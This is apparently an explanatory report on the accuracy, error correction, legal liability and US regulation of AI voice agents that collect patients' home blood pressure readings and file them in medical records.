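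A clinic can't use its number of corrections alone to work out how many errors remain. In the first example it sees 60 corrections, but it would also see 60 if only 0.6% of entries were wrong and the reviewers caught every one.

Planted test errors could separate the two explanations. If the clinic added 50 false entries to the review queue and the nurses caught 15, it would estimate that they catch 30% of errors. The 60 real corrections would then imply about 200 real errors, or 2% of entries. With only 50 tests, the estimate is rough, and the true error rate could plausibly be from about 1.4% to 3.2%. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones. An impossible blood pressure such as 1,150 over 82 is easy to catch, so including it would inflate the estimate of how many errors the nurses catch. A planted misheard number would need a recording of the patient saying the correct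 number, so that the nurses had some chance of catching the error.

### Do review aids help?

Researchers have tested several ways to help clinicians check AI output, but mostly in small studies and apparently never on a voice agent's entries.

Some evidence supports highlighting possible errors. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks an AI-written medical summary against its source, marking statements the source may not support and important source sentences the summary may have left out. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, the share of omissions identified rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the reviews took no longer.

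Most of that gain came from the software. The share of omissions that clinicians detected themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, a difference that could be due to chance in so small a study. The marks also give clinicians more to read. For conversations between doctors and patients, the software marked about 15 of 52 source sentences as possible omissions, and for summaries of hospital stays it marked more than 60% of the source.

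*OmitEHR* (2026) instead ranks possible omissions so that a clinician can check the top few. Two clinicians reviewed its ten best candidates for each of 25 AI-written hospital summaries. Both confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the summaries, compared with 12 for a more conventional AI reviewer, but they often disagreed about individual candidates. At least one clinician judged 141 of the 250 candidates to be meaningful omissions, while both did so for only 71. These results do not show whether a busy clinician would act on the omissions.

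Showing physicians how uncertain the AI's suggestions are may also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe a second trial, with 72 physicians, in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Three of the six AI suggestions again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks, plus a score and a traffic light for each suggestion, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which one helped.

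A traffic-light rating would be less useful for misheard readings if the models that assign it saw only the transcript, which contains the same wrong number as the entry. They could usefully flag these errors only if they also had the audio or the patient's earlier readings.

Other aids make checking more convenient without making it faster. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes a pilot in which three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports with charts of the patient's data beside the text. The physicians easily found the information they needed, but the reviews took as long as before because they still had to verify everything. Their ratings don't show whether they caught more errors. Adding the AI's reasoning may not help, because explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping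 and resurgence of humanness*.

The most promising aid for reviewing a voice agent's entries is probably a link from each number to the few seconds of audio in which the patient said it. No published trial seems to have tested such links with clinicians, or the routine use of planted errors to check their reviewing. Listening to all 10,000 entries in the example would take about 28 hours at ten seconds each. A nurse who has already seen "115" might hear "one fifteen" even if the patient said something else, so a trial should include a version in which nurses type what they hear before they see the agent's number.

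## What happens after a wrong entry is filed, and who answers for it?

Suppose the reviewers miss a misheard reading. The patient's cuff showed 150 over 82, but the agent filed 115 over 82. Her chart already has readings of 154 and 151 from last month, and she has since started taking a new tablet.

### How one wrong number spreads

On the trend graph, her systolic pressure falls by 36 points just after the new prescription, so her doctor concludes that the tablet works and leaves the dose unchanged. If she has also complained of feeling faint, the doctor may reduce the dose, since a pressure of 115 could be the cause. The clinic's quality report counts her as controlled. The doctor writes "home BP 115/82, well controlled" in the visit note, a colleague copies the line into the next note, and someone puts "well controlled" in a referral letter to another hospital. A few months later, an AI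 system summarises the chart for a new doctor as "hypertension, well controlled on current treatment", without the reading or any sign that it came from a telephone call.

In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) warn about this kind of spread. Their letter responds to Coiera and Fraile-Navarro's editorial *AI Scribes* (2026), which calls scribes a "gateway technology" because they determine what information later systems, including other AI tools, receive and use. Sorin and Klang want researchers to follow an error after the clinician signs the note, through later notes, referrals, orders, registries and AI summaries, and to check whether anyone corrected it. Both pieces are about scribes, so they are only indirect evidence about voice agents. A voice agent's error probably spreads faster than a scribe's, because graphs and reports can use a structured value immediately.

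*AI in Clinical Practice*, Lee's talk at a National Academies workshop in April 2026, uses the phrase "laundered history" for what happens when an AI summary treats errors in earlier notes as confirmed. A doctor who finds the same good news in the graph, two notes and a summary may think four sources agree, when all four depend on one misheard word. The workshop was about disability evaluations for Social Security, where a wrong entry might also affect a patient's claim for benefits. Another speaker, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany, described stopping a patient's tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, because of serious side effects, but the AI scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus".

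It is harder to say how often errors spread like this. Sorin and Klang cite a 2017 review on copying and pasting in health records but give no rate for copied errors, and their letter has no new data and was not peer reviewed. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro mention a study in which experts judged that about one in six AI-drafted assessments before anaesthesia would negatively affect clinical decisions. That figure comes from ratings of drafts, not a count of harmed patients. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* (2026), which analysed clinicians' online discussions, found plausible routes from a scribe's error to harm but no independently verified case, which forum posts would be unlikely to provide.

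A wrong blood pressure reading may also do less damage than other errors because new readings replace it. If the patient measures every week, the next few values around 150 will make the 115 look odd. But if the agent calls only twice a year, 115 could remain her latest home reading for six months. A false diagnosis of diabetes could last much longer, since few doctors repeat a test to confirm a diagnosis already in the chart.

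### Correcting the entry and its copies

Someone who suspects an error first needs evidence, either from the memory of the patient's blood pressure monitor or from the call recording, if the clinic kept it. Clinicians can use a new measurement to decide how to treat the patient now, but not to prove what her blood pressure was on the day of the call.

If the reading was hers but the number is wrong, staff can enter 150 and mark the entry as amended. If the reading was her husband's, they should mark it as entered in error. Either way, the chart's history should keep the original value. The doctor may have to explain why she didn't change the dose, and she can't do that if the 115 has been erased. Erasing it may also make the clinic look as though it is hiding something.

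Correcting the original entry doesn't correct everything that came from it. What happens to the copies depends on the chart system, but it will often look like this:

| Where the error went | How it appears | After staff correct the original |
|---|---|---|
| Trend graph | A point at 115 | Usually updates by itself |
| Quality report | A closed care gap | Reopens if the clinic has not submitted the data; otherwise staff must report the change |
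| Later visit notes | "Home BP 115/82, well controlled" | Stays until someone adds a correction to each note |
| Referral letter | "Well controlled" | Stays in the other hospital's records until someone contacts the hospital |
| AI summary | "Well controlled on current treatment" | Stays if someone saved it; a new summary may repeat it from uncorrected notes |

A text search for "115/82" would find the visit notes but not the letter or the summary. The chart's access log is probably more useful, because it lists everyone who opened the record between the filing and the correction. Staff can tell those clinicians directly. The doctor who kept the dose the same especially needs to know, since she has no reason to look at the graph again before the next appointment.

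The clinic should also check other calls that the same version of the software handled, in case the fault affected more patients. To do this, it must know which version that was. NHS Resolution, the body that indemnifies the National Health Service in England against negligence claims, advises organisations to record which AI tools and versions they use at any given time.

The patient may notice the error before anyone else, because she can compare the number in her portal with the one on her monitor. Under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, she can ask the clinic to amend the entry. The clinic has 60 days to respond and can extend this once by up to 30 days. If it agrees, it must link the correction to the affected records and make reasonable efforts to inform people who may have relied on the error. If it refuses because it considers the record accurate and complete, she can submit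 a statement of disagreement, which the clinic must attach or link to the disputed entry.

A recording could settle such a dispute, but the patient may not be able to get it. In *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, Henry reports on *Raphael v. Mantei*, a Washington state case about a scribe's recording of a telehealth visit. On 7 August 2026, a trial judge ruled that the recording served an "administrative purpose" and that the state's medical records law did not entitle the patient to a copy. The American Medical Association (AMA), which published Henry's article, supported the clinic in court, arguing that only the physician's final note reflects professional judgment and that a recording is a temporary aid, like dictation.

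This argument is weaker for a voice agent. If no clinician reviewed the entry, no final note reflects anyone's judgment, and the recording is the closest thing to an original. A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other courts. This ruling dealt with a patient's access to her records, so a patient who sues for negligence might still obtain the recording as evidence.

### Who could be legally liable?

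Adams and colleagues call liability for voice agents a "gray area" in which developers, clinicians and health systems may share or dispute responsibility. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, finds little case law on who owes a duty to the patient or how to divide the blame. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older rules. The discussion below covers US law unless it says otherwise.

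To win a malpractice claim against the clinician who signed the entry, a patient must show that the clinician fell short of what a competent colleague would have done and that this injured her. She has a good argument if the recording clearly contains "one fifty" and clinic policy required the nurse to listen to it. Her argument is weaker if the nurse saw only "115/82" and an approve button, because most competent nurses would probably have approved it too.

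Malpractice also covers a clinician who receives an alert and doesn't act. Suppose the software flags the sudden fall from 151 to 115, and the nurse dismisses the flag because the patient has just started a new medication. That may be a reasonable judgment, since clinicians can't investigate every alert. Dismissing it would be much harder to defend if the flag also included the patient's report of nearly fainting.

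A health system is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, who include most nurses. Many hospital doctors are independent contractors, and the hospital may be liable for their negligence only if it presented them to patients as its own. A patient can also sue the health system for its own negligence, such as choosing an unreliable agent or never checking its accuracy. Medical Economics (2025) lists validation, training, consent and auditing among a hospital's duties when it uses AI. Courts may be less willing to require a hospital to supervise every output.

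The patient could sue the developer for negligence or product liability. Product liability is attractive to her because it is generally strict, so a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took every care. She could argue that the agent's design was defective because it didn't read the number back digit by digit, or that the developer failed to warn clinics about similar-sounding numbers. But courts have hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, which they have tended to treat as a service that advises a clinician, who then decides. This reasoning fits poorly when an agent files a reading without a clinician's decision.

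Some medical device makers can argue that federal approval protects them from state-law claims. In *Dickson v. Dexcom* (2024), a Louisiana court considered whether one of the lighter forms of federal authorisation gives that protection, according to Medical Economics. The case was not about AI, and the defence would not help a developer whose agent has no authorisation. In 2025, Adams and colleagues noted that voice agents were already on sale without clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration. Without device regulation, others have to make sure AI scribes are safe, according to *Liability Risks of Ambient Clinical Workflows With Artificial Intelligence* (Gerke and colleagues, 2025).

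Whomever she sues, the patient has to prove that the error caused her harm, and this may be her biggest problem. Suppose she has a stroke two years later, and better treatment would have cut her risk by a quarter. That treatment would have prevented 25 of every 100 strokes in patients like her, so hers would probably have happened anyway. Civil courts usually ask whether the error more likely than not caused the harm, and a 25% chance falls short. Some states let patients recover damages for the lost chance of a better outcome, but in others she could lose even if everyone agrees the entry was wrong. NHS Resolution adds that current British product liability law may not cover delayed harm, and that harm may take years to become clear.

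### How contracts and insurance shift the cost

A contract can shift the cost of compensating a patient away from the party a court holds liable. The terms that come with clinical AI tools often protect the vendor. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece by a clinician in psychiatric practice, quotes typical wording: "User assumes full responsibility for all clinical decisions." Such terms make it harder for the clinic to recover its costs, but they don't normally stop the patient from suing the developer, because she never agreed to them.

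A health system with enough bargaining power can ask for an indemnity, a promise by the vendor to cover certain losses. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, recommend negotiating licence agreements carefully for this reason. But if a hospital owes a patient $1 million because of a software fault, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at a year's fees of $200,000, the hospital bears the other $800,000. A small practice that accepts standard terms online may recover nothing.

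An indemnity also protects a hospital only if the vendor can pay. NHS Resolution tells organisations to make sure their suppliers hold adequate indemnity cover, which may become harder to buy. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes standard clauses that insurers can add to general liability and product policies to exclude bodily injury arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for other business policies, including errors and omissions cover, which pays for professional mistakes. This exclusion extends to a policyholder's failure to identify content that a third party produced with AI. As of July 2026, it was unclear how many insurers would use these clauses, and some may prefer to cover the risk for a higher premium. A start-up whose insurance has such an exclusion might promise a hospital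 an indemnity it could not afford to honour.

Malpractice insurers, which cover clinicians, have been more accommodating. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company told Medical Economics (2025) that her company had no AI exclusion and would still defend a physician if AI played a role in a claim. She said some other insurers were adding special AI cover or riders. OMIC's *Coverage enhancements coming in 2026* announced explicit cover, from January 2026, for AI tools used in "direct patient treatment". It is unclear whether a call that only collects a reading counts as treatment, so a practice would do well to ask its insurer. ProAssurance, another malpractice insurer, warns that policies written before AI may not adequately address errors that AI contributed to.

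### Lawsuits so far

No public lawsuit or settlement from 2025 or 2026 seems to concern a wrong chart entry by a voice agent. Around September 2026, Healthcare Dive reported no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes either. "That doesn't mean there are zero," Bill Satterwhite, a physician and lawyer, told the publication, because such cases take a long time to move through the courts.

The publicly known lawsuits over AI scribes are mainly about privacy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* describes a proposed class action from November 2025 by a man who says he learned from his visit notes that a San Diego clinic had recorded his appointment without consent. Feldesman's *Health Care Providers Face Lawsuit Over Use of AI Note-Taking Platform* (2026) describes similar claims against Sutter Health and Memorial Healthcare Services. These cases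 may lead clinics to delete recordings quickly or not make them, which would remove the best evidence of what a patient said. Obtaining proper consent would be better.

According to *Doctor Who?*, a newsletter from the digital health investor Rock Health, a Florida man is suing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, because the chatbot allegedly told him to wait when he had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The outcome could influence how courts treat AI developers, but the case differs from one involving a voice agent because he used a consumer chatbot on his own, whereas a health system chooses the voice agent and decides how to use it.

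### Who should answer for an entry that nobody reviewed?

Many insurers and advisers to doctors hold the signing clinician responsible. In *Unexpected Benefit of Using AI Scribes*, written for the Australian insurer Avant, Phan says the clinician is ultimately responsible for using a scribe safely and should always check the note. There is a good case for this. The patient needs an identifiable person who owes her a duty and can change her treatment. If the vendor, the hospital and the doctor all share responsibility, each may assume another has checked the entry. A nurse who knows she will answer for an entry also has a reason to read it before signing.

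But this position does little to identify who is responsible when nobody signed. If the software attaches the name of the doctor who ordered the calls, the name shows only who ordered them. The doctor who later relied on the 115 is not clearly at fault either, since doctors rely every day on readings that someone else put in the chart. She would be more at fault if the entry carried a clear warning that nobody had verified it. Otherwise, either the patient has no one to hold responsible, or a clinician takes the blame because she happened to be the person closest to the software.

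The argument for making developers liable is stronger here. Only the developer can change how the agent recognises and confirms numbers, and it can see errors from many clinics that each see only a few. If it had to pay for the harm, it would have a financial reason to add a digit-by-digit read-back and more reason to measure errors. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro suggest that, without regulatory demands, companies see little commercial value in publishing safety data. Digital Diagnostics, which makes an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, already carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for injuries arising from the system.

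Some participants in PHTI's November 2025 workshop raised the same idea, noting that the clinician in control has been liable for most technologies, but that innovators "may need to assume liability for autonomous system actions". This was a side issue, and the workshop report doesn't say how many participants agreed. They were discussing autonomous clinical decisions such as prescribing. Participants broadly accepted AI for the more modest task of collecting readings, although a wrong reading can lead to the same wrong dose as a prescribing error.

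Developer liability works well for the misheard 115, because the fault was in the software. It works less well if the patient read out last week's number, or if the developer told the clinic to review every entry and the clinic switched review off to save time. A developer that had to pay in all these cases would probably charge more or refuse to sell to clinics it considered careless. The patient would have to persuade a court that the agent was defective, which could be hard because an agent that mishears one number in 200 might still be more accurate than a tired nurse on a bad telephone line.

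That leaves the health system, which chose the agent, set the limits for alerts and decided how much time nurses have for review. If an entry went into the chart without review, the health system usually made that choice and kept the savings. If it also has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to weigh those savings against the risk. Holding it liable is also practical, since NHS Resolution considers claims far more likely against the treating organisation than against the developer. The *AI Scribe Risk Mitigation Checklist for Practices and Clinicians*, from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, lists the organisation's responsibilities separately from the practitioner's.

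The main objection is that many institutions can't judge the software they buy. At the National Academies workshop, Jodyn Platt of the University of Michigan presented figures showing that 65% of hospitals use AI, while 65% evaluate it for accuracy and 44% for bias. She warned of a divide between organisations that can evaluate AI and those that can't. A rural clinic may have no one who could test a voice agent, and the vendor may not share its error rates. A patient may also struggle to show that her hospital was negligent if most hospitals let agents file readings without review, because courts often judge a hospital's care by what other hospitals do.

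Even so, for an entry that nobody reviewed, the health system seems the best party to answer to the patient first. It already has a duty to her, and she shouldn't have to work out whether the fault lay in the speech recognition, the extraction or the clinic's settings before she can make a claim. The health system can then recover the cost from the developer if the software was to blame, provided its contract allows this and it kept the recording. A small clinic has less bargaining power than a large hospital, so standard contracts or a legal rule would have to protect it.

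## Which rules apply when an AI agent writes to a chart?

Most of the relevant rules predate AI voice agents, and each covers only part of the arrangement, such as the software, the chart entry, the phone call or the payment. A health system may be held responsible for a wrong entry even if it broke no rule by letting the agent file it.

### When is a voice agent a medical device?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if the maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless Congress has excluded that function. Under the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), labels, advertisements and sales talk are all evidence of intent, and the hardware the software runs on doesn't matter. A product sold as an outreach assistant could therefore still be a medical device if its brochure promises to detect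 uncontrolled hypertension. The FDA says it will oversee only device functions that could put a patient at risk if they failed.

The agency looks at each function separately, so it may regulate only some of what an AI agent does on a call. For example, recording a blood pressure, interpreting it and advising the patient about it can each have a different regulatory status.

Recording is the least regulated of these. The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes software that lets a user record blood pressure from a device and share it with a clinician or upload it to a certified chart system. An agent that asks for a reading and files it does much the same job, although a person who logs her own reading can see what she has entered. The list also covers software that only transfers, stores, displays or converts the format of device data. This exclusion does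 not seem meant for software that can record a spoken 150 as 115, although a vendor could argue that turning speech into a number is a change of format. If the FDA accepts these comparisons, it will not review the step at which a high reading can be recorded as normal.

Software that judges a reading for a clinician can also escape regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions that Congress set. The software must meet all of them:

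1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a diagnosis or a test result.
3. It gives a clinician recommendations and does not replace or direct her judgment.
4. It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

Home blood pressure readings probably meet the first two conditions. The FDA's examples of medical information include a result of 120/80 from a legally marketed device. A long series of readings could count as a pattern, and the FDA describes a continuum between a single sample and continuous monitoring, but its examples suggest that daily readings are acceptable. Software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings fails the first condition. Software that predicts heart failure admissions from daily heart rate, oxygen and blood pressure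 readings is also a device, but the FDA cites only the third and fourth conditions against it.

Urgency matters more than the type of data. The FDA says software for time-critical decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because clinicians have too little time to check the basis for its recommendations and because of automation bias. It also treats alarms, alerts and the ranking of patients for active monitoring as device functions. But it does not count software that flags out-of-range test results when a doctor orders a drug, if a laboratory or clinician set the range. A weekly list of patients above the clinic's limit of 140 might therefore not be regulated, but Sentinel, the AI that selects patients for contact within an hour, probably would be.

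Software that makes recommendations to patients or their caregivers is the clearest case of what the FDA counts as a device, because Congress's exclusion covers only recommendations to clinicians. The FDA may still choose not to enforce the rules for low-risk functions.

| What the agent does with a reading of 150 over 82 | Likely status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Files it in the chart | Probably not a device function | Resembles logging a reading for a clinician |
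| Adds the patient to a weekly list for a nurse | Uncertain | Not urgent, and the nurse can check the reading against the clinic's limit |
| Alerts a nurse to ring within the hour because the patient also has chest pain | Probably a device function | Supports an urgent decision |
| Tells the patient to take a higher dose | Device function | Recommends treatment to a patient |

This gives vendors a reason not to build in alerts to staff. An agent that recognises a dangerous reading and alerts a nurse may need clearance, while one that only files the reading may not. The FDA's guidance is not binding, and the agency might not pursue a vendor over a simple transfer to staff. But a cautious lawyer could still advise a company to leave the alerts out, even though they make the agent safer.

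Vendors can't avoid the question of whether their agents are devices by calling them wellness products. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle, and excludes any product intended to report physiological values for monitoring or managing a disease. In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells wearable trackers, over a feature that estimated blood pressure daily. The National Law Review reports that the FDA accused WHOOP of marketing the feature without the required clearance and objected to the phrase "medical grade". But a product outside the wellness policy is not automatically a device, so a company whose agent only records readings could still rely on the comparison with logging software.

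### Has the FDA cleared a voice agent?

The FDA has cleared at least one product that patients can talk to. UpDoc (2026) announced in June that it had clearance for what it calls the first medical device software with patient-facing large language models. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), from the consultancy Innolitics, traces this to an FDA clearance of 23 December 2025 for prescription software that manages insulin in adults with type 2 diabetes. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, patients enter data by voice or chat and receive new instructions under a treatment plan specified by their healthcare provider. Because the product gives treatment advice, its clearance doesn't settle whether an agent that only collects blood pressure readings needs clearance.

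The law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*, explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model handles only the conversation. The FDA cleared the product in the same category as drug dose calculators. This design prevents the language model from inventing a dose, but the algorithm can still receive a wrong number from the conversation. If a patient says her blood sugar is 115 and the software records 150, the algorithm might calculate an insulin increase she doesn't need, and her blood sugar could fall too low. For blood pressure, recording 150 as 115 is usually the more dangerous error.

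UpDoc says its platform documents each intervention in the chart, so it is the closest example to a cleared voice agent with write-back. The clearance covers insulin management, so a health system that used the same technology for blood pressure calls would have to consider again whether it counts as a medical device.

The FDA is still working out how to regulate products like this. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) outlines a possible "competency assessment", loosely based on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency would base its requirements on a device's clinical significance and autonomy.

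Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a concern in the paper that applies directly to voice agents, which is that a conversation can begin with information and move towards telling the patient what to do. A patient who has just read out 150 may well ask, "Is that bad? Should I take another tablet?" The agent's reply could be medical advice, whatever the vendor intended. The FDA is also considering whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes such a reply less directive. A vendor could test many such conversations before release, but not every one a patient might start.

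Mondaq reports that the FDA may accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. For voice agents, this would work only if monitoring included the cuff readings, since a falsely normal entry rarely leads to a complaint. The FDA's paper is not policy or draft guidance and creates no duties. Comments closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds.

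### Who has to sign the entry?

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must follow federal rules on medical records, whether or not the FDA regulates their software. Under 42 CFR 482.24, every entry must be legible, complete, dated and timed. The person responsible for providing or evaluating the service must also authenticate the entry, which means taking responsibility for it with a signature or an equivalent electronic act.

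An AI agent presumably can't authenticate its own entry, because it isn't a person. Since no staff member made the call, the clinician who evaluates the reading is the natural person to sign. In its instructions for hospital inspectors, CMS (2009) expects authors to verify entries through a specific action, and does not accept a failure to object within a set time as authentication. A system that marks a reading as "reviewed" if nobody objects within seven days would therefore be hard to defend.

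This rule is the closest thing in US law to a general duty of human review, but it is weaker than it looks. It sets no deadline for signing a blood pressure reading, so a hospital can file the entry first and have a nurse authenticate it later. It also doesn't require her to compare the number with a recording. If she signs 80 entries with one click, she may not have checked any of them.

A hospital might also argue that a patient's own readings are not entries in its official record until a clinician adopts them. That argument would be reasonable if the readings stayed in a separate queue, but much less so once they were used in the trend graph and the quality report. Independent doctors' offices are not subject to the hospital rule, although state law, insurers and professional boards have their own requirements for records.

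The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) also requires hospitals to prevent unauthorised people from altering records. A hospital would therefore be wise to give the agent its own account, which can add readings but not change a nurse's. If the agent files readings under a nurse's login, it will look as if the nurse took them.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires clinics and their vendors to protect electronic health information from improper alteration or destruction, which the rule calls protecting its integrity. They must also have systems that record and examine activity, which is why charts have audit trails. A misheard 115 can meet both requirements if the agent had permission to file it and nobody tampered with it afterwards. The chart would then preserve the wrong number, and the audit trail would show when the agent filed it.

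HIPAA is more useful once someone suspects an error, because it gives patients the right to request an amendment. It also requires a clinic to verify who is asking before it discloses health information, so an agent shouldn't read out last month's blood pressure before confirming who is on the phone. A vendor that handles patient data for a clinic needs a business associate agreement, a contract that requires it to protect the data.

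Texas has come closer to regulating AI-generated records directly. SB 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes if they meet several conditions, including reviewing all AI-created records according to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. They must also tell patients that they use AI. Civil penalties start at $5,000 per violation and can reach $250,000 for intentional violations for financial gain.

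The duty to review "all records" applies only when a clinician uses AI diagnostically, which includes having it recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. An agent that files a blood pressure of 150 over 82 without comment arguably makes no diagnosis. If it adds "uncontrolled hypertension, consider a higher dose", the duty very likely applies. A clinic in Texas would be wise to review both kinds of entry, since it may be hard to convince a regulator that the reading had nothing to do with diagnosis.

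### Does the patient have to agree to the call?

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act generally requires a caller to have the patient's consent before using an artificial or prerecorded voice to call her mobile phone, except in an emergency. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces the law, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A patient can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. A programme of 15,000 calls, the size of Atrium Health's pilot, would risk at least $7.5 million if it had no valid consent.

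Most clinics probably have consent for ordinary follow-up calls. Since 2015, the FCC has taken the position that a patient who gives a healthcare provider her number agrees to receive healthcare calls from it, within the scope of that consent. Consent is less certain if an insurer bought the number from a data company, or if the call's real purpose is to sell her something. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's interpretation of the law in lawsuits over such calls, so a court could take a stricter view.

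Some healthcare calls to mobile phones are exempt from the consent requirement, but the exemption fits voice agents poorly, so it is better to get consent. Exempt calls must be free to the patient, serve a listed purpose such as a wellness check or follow-up after a hospital stay, and generally last no longer than a minute. The Spanish anticoagulant calls averaged more than three minutes. A blood pressure call takes even longer if the agent lets the patient rest before measuring, so a clinic that relies on the exemption has a reason to skip the rest, even though it makes the reading more accurate.

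Some states, including California, also require everyone on a confidential call to agree before it is recorded. A clinic that wants the recording as evidence of what the patient said should ask for consent at the start of the call and decide in advance what the agent does if the patient refuses.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices to disclose when they use generative AI to communicate with patients about clinical information. In a spoken exchange, the patient must be told at the beginning and end that AI generated the communication, and must also be told how to reach a human. The law doesn't cover messages about scheduling and billing.

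AB 3030 exempts communications that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed. A portal message can wait in a nurse's queue for that review, but a voice agent replies within a second or two, so nobody can review the reply before the patient hears it, and checking the transcript the next day is too late. The exemption also applies only to what the patient receives. Reviewing that communication and checking the blood pressure entered in the patient's chart are separate tasks, and a nurse may do one without the other.

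Other states have simpler rules. Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, requires providers to disclose the use of AI in a healthcare service or treatment by the date they first provide it, with an allowance for emergencies. California's AB 489 bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the care, so an agent can have a friendly name but shouldn't introduce itself as "your nurse Anna".

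### Will anyone pay for a spoken reading?

A practice can't bill Medicare for a spoken reading under the remote physiologic monitoring codes, because it doesn't count as that service. Since January 2026, a practice can bill for a device that sends data on as few as 2 days in a 30-day period, down from 16, but the upload rule hasn't changed. Other codes in the group cover the time clinicians and their staff spend managing the patient's care, including talking to her. Her conversation with software presumably doesn't count towards that time.

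However, Medicare has a separate code, 99474, for blood pressure that patients measure themselves and report to the practice. It covers two readings a minute apart, twice a day, over 30 days, with at least 12 readings in total. The practice must calculate the average and give the patient a treatment plan. The patient's device must be validated for accuracy but doesn't have to transmit data, so a spoken reading could qualify.

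One call a year to close a care gap would yield far fewer than 12 readings. A clinic could have an agent call every few days and collect several readings at a time from the monitor's memory, but each extra reading is another one the agent could mishear. If one of 12 readings enters the chart as 115 instead of 150, the average falls by about three points, which could matter near a limit. Someone also has to look at the average to decide on the plan, so the payment rule involves a clinician, though it doesn't require her to verify each reading.

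Medicare is also experimenting with payment for results through ACCESS, a model that CMS announced in December 2025 and that is due to start in July 2026. It pays organisations for meeting health targets in conditions such as hypertension instead of for each service. The FDA announced a companion pilot, TEMPO, in which it may hold off enforcing some device requirements for products used in the model. Paying for lower blood pressure makes more sense than paying for uploads, but, like the Star Ratings, it rewards falsely normal readings unless someone verifies them.

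The blood pressure measure behind Emory's Star Rating is more permissive than the monitoring codes. It is part of HEDIS, NCQA's set of quality measures, which most American health plans use. The measure accepts readings that patients take and report themselves, provided they use a digital device and the result is in the medical record. It excludes readings patients take with a manual cuff and stethoscope. NCQA doesn't require a clinician to collect the reading, and the measure doesn't appear to require a clinician to review it either.

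The HEDIS measure uses the most recent date in the year with a reading. If that date has several readings, the measure takes the lowest systolic and the lowest diastolic value. This is reasonable for nerves or a badly timed measurement, but it works badly for misheard numbers. Suppose an agent files 115 over 82, and a nurse calls back the same afternoon and records 150 over 82. Unless she marks the first reading as an error, the measure uses 115 and the patient still appears to have controlled blood pressure.

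### Guidance from accreditors and medical boards

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. They recommend that hospitals set up formal governance, tell patients about AI where appropriate, test tools for risk and bias, monitor them after deployment, and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary and does not include anything as specific as having a nurse approve each reading. For voice agents, the most useful recommendation is probably continued monitoring, because a vendor can change the speech recogniser without any noticeable difference in the call.

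State medical boards have authority over doctors but not over software. In a 2024 policy, the Federation of State Medical Boards advises them to hold physicians responsible for how they use AI, including when they accept or reject its suggestions. This works when a doctor sees the suggestion, but it offers little guidance when the system attaches a doctor's name to a reading she never opened. The last section discussed liability in that situation.

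### Utah's pilot, and the idea of a licence for AI

Utah has gone further than any of these bodies by letting an AI system perform a task that normally needs a clinician. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular rules for a company that is testing a product. The pilot covered about 190 common drugs and excluded controlled substances, such as opioid painkillers.

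Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone in that class. If they found no errors, the state could be about 95% confident that the true error rate for that class was below 1.2%. That limit is a decent start for a low-risk drug, though it still allows up to about 12 errors in 1,000 renewals. The estimate also assumes that the doctors catch the errors, but physicians in the portal-message simulation missed about two-thirds of them.

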